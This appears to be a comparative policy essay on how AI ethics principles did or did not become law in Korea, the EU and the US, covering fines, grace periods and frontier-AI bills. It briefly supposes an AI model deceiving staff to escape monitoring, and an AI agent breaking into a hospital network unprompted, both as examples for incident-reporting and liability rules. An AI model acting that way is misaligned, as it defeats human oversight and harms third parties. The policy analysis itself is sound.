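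Korea's AI Act requires foreign companies above a certain user or revenue threshold to appoint a representative in Korea. The EU has a similar requirement for foreign providers of any size, but Korea's own privacy law was a closer model. Some foreign companies had complied with that law by appointing unrelated firms, and parliament tightened the rule from April 2025. The AI Act's requirement seems to stem from legislators' earlier trouble reaching foreign technology companies.

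The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU's maximum depends on the violation, and the lowest is 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of worldwide turnover. That fixed amount is about 370 times the Korean maximum, which is much closer to the 20 million won that Korea's privacy law sets for breaches of its representative rules. The Korean maximum doesn't grow with the size of the company, so it would worry a start-up far more than a multinational.

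### Promotion in the same law

In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, Yang (양승엽, 2025) divides AI laws into a European type, which stresses basic rights, and an American type, which promotes industry. He describes the Korean Act as a mixture of the two that leans somewhat toward promoting industry.

The Act's structure supports his view. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official contents list, the chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles, on subjects such as training data, data centres and start-ups. Only six articles, 31 to 36, set out the duties of AI companies. The ministry both promotes the industry and enforces these duties.

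Three of the 17 articles are amendments. The government promulgated the amending law on 20 January 2026, two days before the original Act took effect. The new articles cover help with the cost of using AI products and support for research institutes. When the amendments took effect on 21 July, public institutions also had to give AI products priority consideration when purchasing, according to the business newspaper Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). A revised decree defined the "AI-vulnerable groups" eligible for support and provided for help to start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

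The law's support for vulnerable groups is perhaps the best evidence that the ethics standards influenced it. The 2020 standards called for vulnerable people to have access to AI as part of the common good, and the law now allows the state to pay for that access. The subsidy also creates customers for Korean AI companies, so an industry ministry would have had a reason to propose it even without the standards. Either way, this provision makes access a task for the government and places no new duty on AI companies.

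### Principles that followed the law

The Act provided for the ethics principles of August 2026, and its definition of "AI ethics" gave them their starting point. That definition, one of eleven in the Act according to a summary in Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal journal, is based on respect for human dignity. The ministry then replaced only one of the three values from 2020, changing the fitness of technology to the sustainability of humanity.

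Officials released a first draft in May and held a large public forum on 14 August, according to Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026). The government warns in the explanatory notes to the final text, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), that the notes should not be read as adding new duties. It also declines to rank the values, and says that when two principles conflict, the people involved should discuss the situation and find a balance. A company could therefore claim to have followed the principles whether it gave up some privacy for safety or some safety for privacy.

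The principles address more people than the Act does. They make users responsible as well as developers, a change reported in Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026). Under the principles, for example, users should not bypass safeguards or blame the AI for their own decisions. The Act's duties apply only to those who develop AI or offer it as a business, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that they mostly apply to both groups in the same way. Korea's early guidelines suggested separate duties for developers, providers and users, and these appear much more clearly in the voluntary principles than in the Act.

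Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants industries and companies to write concrete codes for individual services. The ministry has similarly promised case-based guidance and self-assessment checklists for each sector, The Korea Times reported. The checklists could become important if public buyers asked to see them, as they do with impact assessments, but the principles don't require anyone to submit one.

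These principles came after the law, so their agreement with it can't count as a successful prediction. A researcher who checked whether the leading value in each country's latest principles also appears in its AI law would count Korea as a match, since dignity is in both texts. But this would show only that a ministry wrote principles consistent with the statute that authorised them. The 2020 standards are a fairer starting point. From them, a reader could have predicted the word "dignity" in the purpose clause, and perhaps a concern with safety, but very little about compute thresholds or domestic representatives.

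The 2026 principles could still predict later rules. Their draft included disclosure of training data, which would have been a good test, but the final transparency principle doesn't mention it. Objections from companies such as Kakao may explain the omission. If parliament eventually requires all AI companies to disclose their training data, it will have gone further than the principles.

### Does the Act put people above machines?

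Gal found that Korean policy ranked people clearly above machines. Under the 2020 standards, human beings likewise have a value that cannot be exchanged for AI or a machine. If this ranking shaped the law, we would expect Korea to require more human oversight than other countries do.

| | Human oversight of consequential AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Companies must ensure that people supervise high-impact AI | In force, with fines suspended |
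| EU | Detailed duties for high-risk AI | Adopted but postponed |
| China | Ethics reviewers check whether users can intervene in a system | In force, with penalties only under other laws |
| Japan | No duty on companies in the AI Promotion Act | Voluntary guidelines |

Korea requires more than Japan, which Gal placed nearest the opposite end of the scale, and this gives the prediction some support. The prediction fails for the EU, which began with autonomy and fundamental rights but has the most detailed oversight rule of the three. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to override its output or stop it, and that two people confirm a match for some uses of biometric identification. Korea's Act includes human supervision as one item in a list, and that item may well be a shorter copy of the EU's rule.

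Korea would rank first in a comparison of the duties that apply today, because the European rules have been postponed. A bank that uses AI to assess loans in Seoul and Paris currently has a duty under AI law to supervise the system in Seoul but not in Paris. Neither government can yet fine the bank for a breach.

Prohibitions are a harder test of whether the dignity principle shaped the law. The EU bans eight AI practices and Korea bans none. Oh Byung-il, director of the Korean group Digital Justice Network, contrasted the two in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, citing the EU's bans on exploiting human vulnerabilities and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Under Korea's 2026 principles, companies should also not exploit people's vulnerabilities, but this appears only in the explanatory notes to a voluntary text.

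The voluntary 2026 principles are even softer on human oversight than the binding Act, although people usually expect ethics to be more demanding than law. Under the principles, people should "endeavour" to make intervention possible "where necessary", and the notes explain that it is becoming difficult for humans to supervise every process or be involved in each decision. However, the principles cover all AI, while the Act's oversight duty covers only high-impact systems.

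### A year without fines

In September 2025 the ministry described its plan for the Act's decree as "minimum necessary regulation", with a guidance period before any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The aim was to limit confusion and the burden on companies, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The November draft decree set a guidance period of at least one year. The day before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

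If a lender let AI reject loan applications without an employee supervising it, the lender would breach Article 34, because lending is a high-impact area. Under the Act, the ministry could inspect the lender's offices, demand its records and order it to introduce supervision. The ministry could fine the lender only for disobeying that order. During the grace period, the ministry would probably not investigate unless it judged that the rejections had violated applicants' human rights.

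This is close to the indirect penalty Japan now plans. But if the lender also failed to tell applicants beforehand that it was using AI, the ministry could fine it directly for that once the grace period ends. In Korea, the sanction is stronger for transparency, a value nearly every country promises, than for human supervision, the duty that best fits the country's ranking of people above machines.

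The government has suspended fines since the Act took effect, so the Act's penalties remain untested. Korea's privacy regulator, by contrast, announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over possible breaches of the privacy law. That law did not depend on AI principles, and it has so far led to a more forceful intervention than the Act has.

The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it, the Electronic Times reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026). The federation argued that the transparency standard was unclear and that the ministry had not finalised its detailed notice on the duties for high-impact AI. A developer quoted in its report feared having to rebuild systems if the provisional rules changed. Small firms may be even less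 ready. In a survey presented to parliament in January, only 2 percent of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing for the Act.

These complaints have some merit, because a company can't easily prepare for a duty that officials haven't defined yet. The delay also has defenders. At an event in October, Amazon's cloud division praised Korea's choice of guidance over punishment in the first year as a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon has a stake in this, because many of those countries' rules would apply to it.

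The employers' federation also made an argument about values when it asked the government to apply the Act in line with its original purpose, which the federation described as promoting and developing industry. Article 1 includes national competitiveness, but it lists human rights and dignity first.

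## How much of Europe's ethics guidelines became law in the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act turns most of the expert group's seven 2019 requirements into legal duties, which is more than China, Japan or Korea did with their own principles. The group wrote its requirements for all AI, but most of the duties cover only high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, or safety parts of products such as medical devices. Most of the duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

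In the table, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

| Requirement of 2019 | Duties in the AI Act | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems (Article 14); ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | A general duty to respect autonomy |
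| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Robustness of systems that are not high-risk |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training data (Article 10) | Privacy itself, which other EU law covers |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); telling people about chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50); explaining some decisions (Article 86) | Explanations of most other AI decisions |
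| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); assessment of effects on rights by some deployers (Article 27) | A ban on discrimination as such; diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy figures in the documentation of general-purpose models (Annex XI) | Nearly everything else |
| Accountability | Logs, quality management and incident reports (Articles 12, 17 and 73); fines (Article 99) | Outside audits of most systems |

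Oversight, robustness, transparency and accountability became fairly full duties for high-risk systems. Privacy and fairness did so in part, and well-being hardly at all.

Many of these gaps go back to the Commission's first proposal, of April 2021. In *AIA in-depth #3b*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the expert group, compared that proposal with the guidelines. It listed six missing requirements: human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, environmental well-being and societal well-being. Legislators later closed some of the gaps. For example, ALLAI wanted people affected by AI decisions to have a right to request an explanation, and Article 86 of the final law gives them that right for certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

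Privacy is missing mainly because the EU already had a law on it, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. Article 22 of that law lets people contest many fully automated decisions and ask for a person to step in. This is probably the strongest right Europeans have against such decisions, and it is three years older than the guidelines.

The Act deals with fairness mostly through rules on data, and fairness checks can conflict with privacy. For example, to check whether its AI system rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority, a lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The guidelines asked developers to reason through such conflicts and document them. In July 2026 legislators settled this conflict in the digital omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Providers and deployers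 of any AI system may now use sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, as long as they delete the data afterwards and do not share it. ALLAI had wanted an earlier, narrower version of this permission removed.

Well-being shows the same pattern as harmony in China and dignity in Korea. Article 1 of the AI Act lists environmental protection among the law's purposes, but the Act imposes hardly any binding duties to achieve it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, officials must instead help companies write voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover energy efficiency, inclusive design teams and "Union ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI".

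### The recital that recalls the guidelines

The Act's fullest reference to the guidelines is in *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which summarises the seven requirements and calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It says developers should apply the principles to the design of AI models "when possible", and that the principles should in any case be a basis for codes of conduct.

The formula "have adopted this Regulation" separates the recitals from the binding articles that follow. Judges may use a recital to interpret an article, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from the article.

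Suppose an environmental group complains that a company's hiring software wastes electricity, and quotes the recital's words on sustainability. No article limits the energy use of hiring software, so a court would have no rule to interpret. Now suppose a rejected applicant finds out that the employee overseeing the software approved a rejection every nine seconds. The Act requires effective human oversight of such software. A court could use the recital, which refers to systems that humans can "appropriately" control and oversee, to help decide whether nine seconds per decision is enough.

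The principles came close to having more force. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with six general principles for all AI systems, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. They matched the expert group's seven requirements but left out accountability. Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says everyone the law covers should "make every effort" to follow them. Parliament and the national governments reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. In the final law, the principles appear only in the recital.

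The drafting history adds to what the final text shows, because legislators had a draft that would have extended the guidelines to all AI, at least as a duty to try to follow them, and chose not to enact it.

### Duties the guidelines did not foresee

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mostly by their intended use. That works for hiring software but not for a model that can write poems, code and medical advice. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the Act. In June 2023, Parliament added specific requirements for "foundation models", which the Commission had covered only in a limited way or not at all, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023).

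Under the final law, companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and give information to other companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market or society). The expert group's requirement of robustness and safety broadly fits these duties, but no one could have predicted from it that Europe would regulate models separately from their uses, have the Commission supervise them, or set a training compute threshold.

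The guidelines predicted the AI Act's rules for hiring, lending and other established uses much better than its rules on general-purpose models. This seriously weakens the case for the guidelines as a predictor of safety regulation, because the rules on general-purpose models are the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI.

### The red lines

Some members of the expert group wanted to rule out certain uses of AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said in 2019 that he had helped draw up "red lines", including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final guidelines listed both only as "critical concerns", along with covert AI systems and the use of AI to identify and track individuals. Metzinger called the result ethics washing.

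The law is stricter than the guidelines on several of these points. The 2021 proposal would have banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition in public places. The final Act bans eight. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, which addresses the concern about covert AI. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military systems.

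A reader of the 2019 text could therefore have guessed some of the practices the AI Act would address, but not that it would ban them. The dispute inside the group would have given a better indication of the law than the compromise it published. This matters for measuring the influence of principles, because a text that 52 experts have to agree on may be milder than what the politicians who commissioned it are prepared to enact.

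In July 2026 legislators added two more bans, bringing the total to ten. Both have applied since 2 December. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system designed for either purpose, or a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

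In the omnibus's recitals, the European Union justifies these bans by citing victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life". Violating the bans can lead to the Act's highest fine. Dignity has thus gone from a stated value to an enforceable duty, which has not clearly happened in Korea. The guidelines probably contributed little to this change, though. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article protected dignity long before the AI principles existed.

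### Ethics or product safety?

*The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri's study of the 2021 proposal, gives the most detailed argument that ethics shaped the Act. Burri, an international lawyer who co-wrote part of an AI ethics charter for the IEEE, describes a process of "norm diffusion" in which researchers, professional bodies and companies publish overlapping ethical norms, the norms spread informally, and legislatures eventually make them binding.

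Burri traces three groups of duties in the Act to earlier ethical norms. The data rules (Article 10) reflect calls to avoid bias made in the IEEE charter, the Montreal Declaration and a statement by American computer scientists. The transparency rules (Article 13) have parallels in the Asilomar principles, and the robustness rules (Article 15) in the 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, among others.

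This is good evidence that the Act covers topics that AI ethics had already made familiar. It is weaker evidence that AI ethics influenced the Act, because biased and opaque systems were widely known problems by 2021, and a competent drafter would have dealt with them anyway. It also gives little support to the cultural explanation, because many of the texts Burri cites come from outside Europe, and Japan has not turned its AI society's norms into similar duties for companies.

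Burri could not trace everything in the Act to ethical texts. None of them had called for the comprehensive risk management system that Article 9 requires, and the division of AI into levels of risk was largely absent from them. The rival view is that these parts, and most of the Act's mechanisms, come from European product-safety law.

Under the AI Act, a company with high-risk hiring software will go through much the same steps as a toy maker that wants to sell in the EU. The toy maker checks its product against safety requirements, documents the results, declares that the toy complies and adds the CE mark. Inspectors can later test toys on sale and order a recall. The Commission's proposal calls the Act "Union harmonisation legislation", the term for laws that set common product rules, and applies the existing market surveillance system to it "in its entirety". The Act's main legal basis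 is the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so a law to protect them from AI had to take a form like this.

The omnibus strengthens the case for reading the Act as one product law among many. It moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. It also lets the Commission limit some AI duties where product rules already give equal protection.

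Product-safety law explains better than ethics does which of the seven requirements became duties. A company can measure a system's accuracy, keep logs and write instructions, and an inspector can check all of this, but there is no agreed test for whether hiring software is good for society. Privacy is the main exception, since inspectors can check it, but the EU had already regulated it elsewhere. Product-safety law cannot explain the bans, the right to an explanation or the assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

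The product approach also affects how demanding the duties are. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce risks until the remaining ones are "judged acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. Providers also assess their own compliance in all but a few cases. Burri calls the results "soft duties" and argues that the law kept some of the leniency of ethics. *AI Act User Friendly Version*, by the Portuguese law firm VdA, also calls many of the obligations self-regulatory and gives this as the reason for the high fines. ALLAI wanted outsiders to assess every high-risk system, which would have made the duties much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

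### One institution behind both texts

The European Commission initiated both the guidelines and the law. It set up the expert group in June 2018 as part of its AI strategy and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission dates the start of preparatory work on the law to the group's creation. The guidelines and the Act were thus stages of one programme, much as China's ethical norms and rules were.

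Politicians had also promised a law before anyone could see how well the guidelines worked. Larsson recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, as a candidate for Commission president in 2019, pledged to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications of AI" within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published a white paper within that time, but didn't propose the law until more than 16 months after she took office. Larsson also quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, a member of the expert group, who warned that ethics could become a "fig leaf" for technology companies, though in Europe the guidelines at least did not prevent binding rules.

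The experts divided trustworthy AI into three parts (lawful, ethical and robust), and their guidelines covered only the last two. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021) describes the Commission's proposal as an attempt to supply the lawful part. If so, the Act complements the guidelines more than it enacts them, and we should not expect all seven requirements to reappear in it.

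The Commission's influence is hard to separate from that of a European tradition, because the Commission is itself European. Still, if a shared tradition put the guidelines' values into law, the elected Parliament and the national governments should have added the values that the Commission's proposal left out. They did this in part, with more bans and the right to an explanation, which is the best evidence for the tradition. But they also rejected the general principles, which would have brought the guidelines' whole list closer to binding force. The duties that match the guidelines most closely were mostly in the Commission's first draft.

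The Commission's reasons were also partly commercial from the beginning. In April 2019 it presented its approach to AI ethics as a way to strengthen citizens' trust and build "a competitive advantage for European AI companies", and in the same document it described AI as a tool that has to serve people. It proposed the omnibus when it became more worried about costs to business. Europe's traditions did not change between 2021 and 2025, so they cannot explain why the Commission first proposed the duties and then asked to postpone them.

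Cultural tradition may still explain why Europe legislated at all. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most governments responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. A less cultural explanation for that choice is that the EU has a small budget and does much of its governing by regulating the single market.

### What applies in December 2026

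| Rules | Apply from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Two new bans | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
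| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the maximum is whichever figure is higher, so a company with annual sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for breaking one of the bans.

The omnibus postponed the deadlines in the two high-risk rows, the first by 16 months and the second by a year. In the recitals, the EU blames late technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their authorities. These reasons are plausible, because a company cannot easily show compliance when there are no standards to follow and no authority to check it. The Korean law firm 화우 stressed that the EU had postponed the deadlines, not the requirements, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026).

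The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules widens an exemption. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

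The omnibus softened one duty outright. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

Of the seven requirements, transparency is the one the Act now applies most widely. Since August, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. The rules on oversight, data quality and robustness, which are closer to what most people mean by safety, do not apply until 2027 and 2028.

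The most important change of 2026 for frontier AI is that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The table of contents in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists separate powers to request documents, evaluate models and request measures. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet hold every model to the full rules.

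The omnibus also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. During an inspection, the office can enter business premises in the EU, examine records and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual sales. The office can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding, so some investigations may end without a fine.

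The office must publish its decisions on these systems, including the company's name and any penalty, but it may be a while before many appear. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, came in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. By that standard, four months of powers over general-purpose models is too short to show how strictly the Commission will use them.

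## Why do the United States and Britain regulate differently from Europe on similar principles?

The United States, Britain and the EU have all endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and most people would place their ethical traditions much closer to each other than to China's. Their rules still differ, which suggests that stated values don't determine law. The EU has a detailed statute with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and Britain left existing regulators to apply its principles.

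### Federal policy before and after January 2025

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had no legal force, but the Biden administration built on it. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 cited it in a paragraph on equity and civil rights. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI systems that affect people's rights, notify people of adverse decisions and let them appeal to a human. This made several of the Blueprint's protections mandatory, but only for the government's own use of AI.

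The order's main duty on companies had little to do with the Blueprint. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. The Blueprint gave no basis for predicting a compute threshold or the use of defence powers.

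President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later he signed a new one, which made "global AI dominance" the goal and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A change in American culture does not explain so quick a reversal. Trump had also supported the OECD principles, which his first administration endorsed in 2019, before he removed the main federal rule on AI safety.

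This reversal is strong evidence against a cultural explanation of federal policy, but a president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that culture influences Congress, which had not put the revoked policy into law.

Some duties also remained after the wording changed. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its 2024 instructions and dropped the category of "rights-impacting" AI. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, have people oversee it and offer a way to appeal. A researcher who searched only for the Blueprint's terms would miss much of the protection that agencies still have to provide.

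The new value of freedom from ideological bias went from principle to enforceable rule in about six months. In July 2025 Trump signed an order on bias in the AI tools that the government uses, one of three described in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. Agencies must include a requirement to avoid such bias in their contracts for language models, and a company that breaches it can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. Like China's duty to uphold core socialist values, the requirement concerns the political content of a model's output, but it applies only to models that the government buys.

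### What the state laws require

The binding American rules written for frontier models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

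| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Companies with the most duties | Developers with a model trained above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
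| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If a large developer finds that its model has deceived staff to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, SB 53 requires the company to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law doesn't order the company to withdraw the model. Its further duties depend mainly on the framework it wrote itself, so a company that promised little in its framework has few.

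SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not cover discrimination or privacy, two of the Blueprint's five headings. It also generally gives individuals no rights they can claim, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under it. The main exception is that employees who report dangers can sue if the company retaliates.

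A dispute in February 2026 showed how the law might work in practice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards applied only to models that were also highly autonomous. The framework's meaning mattered because, under SB 53, a company's own framework sets much of the standard it must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

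The penalties are tiny next to the EU's 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the duties are more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules. For most of 2025 and 2026, California's policy on these frameworks was closer to the EU's than to the federal government's, which is hard to explain by a difference between American and European values.

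### The fight over state law

In 2025 and 2026, people in Washington proposed several versions of pre-emption for AI, in which federal law would override state law. By December, the main bills on frontier AI no longer included provisions to override stronger state laws.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate budget provision | Ten-year moratorium for states that want certain broadband funds |
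| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal action against "varying State laws" |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Three-year pre-emption |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Federal law overrides them |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger state laws remain |

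The first row comes from Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House describes its December order as protection from a "costly compliance regime". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft, and FAI, an American think tank, describes the narrower July version. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the September draft combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

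The June draft was stricter than state law in some ways. Large developers would have needed an audit twice a year, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A violation lasting 30 days could have led to a $30 million fine, ten times the highest penalty in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a safety incident did not require actual harm but, unlike the state laws, left out models that deceive their developers to escape control. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its pre-emption of state law would make it harmful overall.

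Opposition to pre-emption came from both left and right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed, and for mandatory independent audits.

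Liberty, like harmony in China, can justify opposite policies, so an American love of liberty did not predict whether federal law would pre-empt state AI laws. Supporters of pre-emption could appeal to a company's freedom to build without permission, and opponents could appeal to a state's freedom to govern itself.

### From self-policing to three bills

Federal policy changed again in 2026, this time without a change of president. Bullock dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Until then, Bullock writes, the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

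On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess certain frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

The order's language had hardly changed. The purpose section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still opposes stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the order as published in the Federal Register (2026) still refers to "our global AI dominance". A comparison of the stated aims of January 2025 and June 2026 would have missed the most important change in federal AI policy between those dates.

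The federal government may also have taken coercive action without an AI statute. The office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. If so, the strictest federal action on a frontier model so far rested on an export law unconnected to the Blueprint or the OECD's principles.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later.

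In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each should have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a plan for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. This is soft law with a timetable, much like early AI policy in Japan and Korea, although the president who negotiated it shows little interest in harmony or consensus as values.

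*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
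| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Official approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties, with one Republican |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Regulators could also require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill's sponsors had released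 an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. For example, a developer could be liable if its AI agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to. Of the American measures on frontier AI, this comes closest to the Blueprint's promise of protections for individuals. But its sponsors wrote it four years after the Blueprint, and the real hacking incidents that the public had learned of by then are a more likely cause.

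None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and most bills in Congress fail. But in 18 months, serious proposals have moved from a ten-year ban on state rules to federal licensing, which would go further than Europe has gone for frontier models.

### Britain's promised bill

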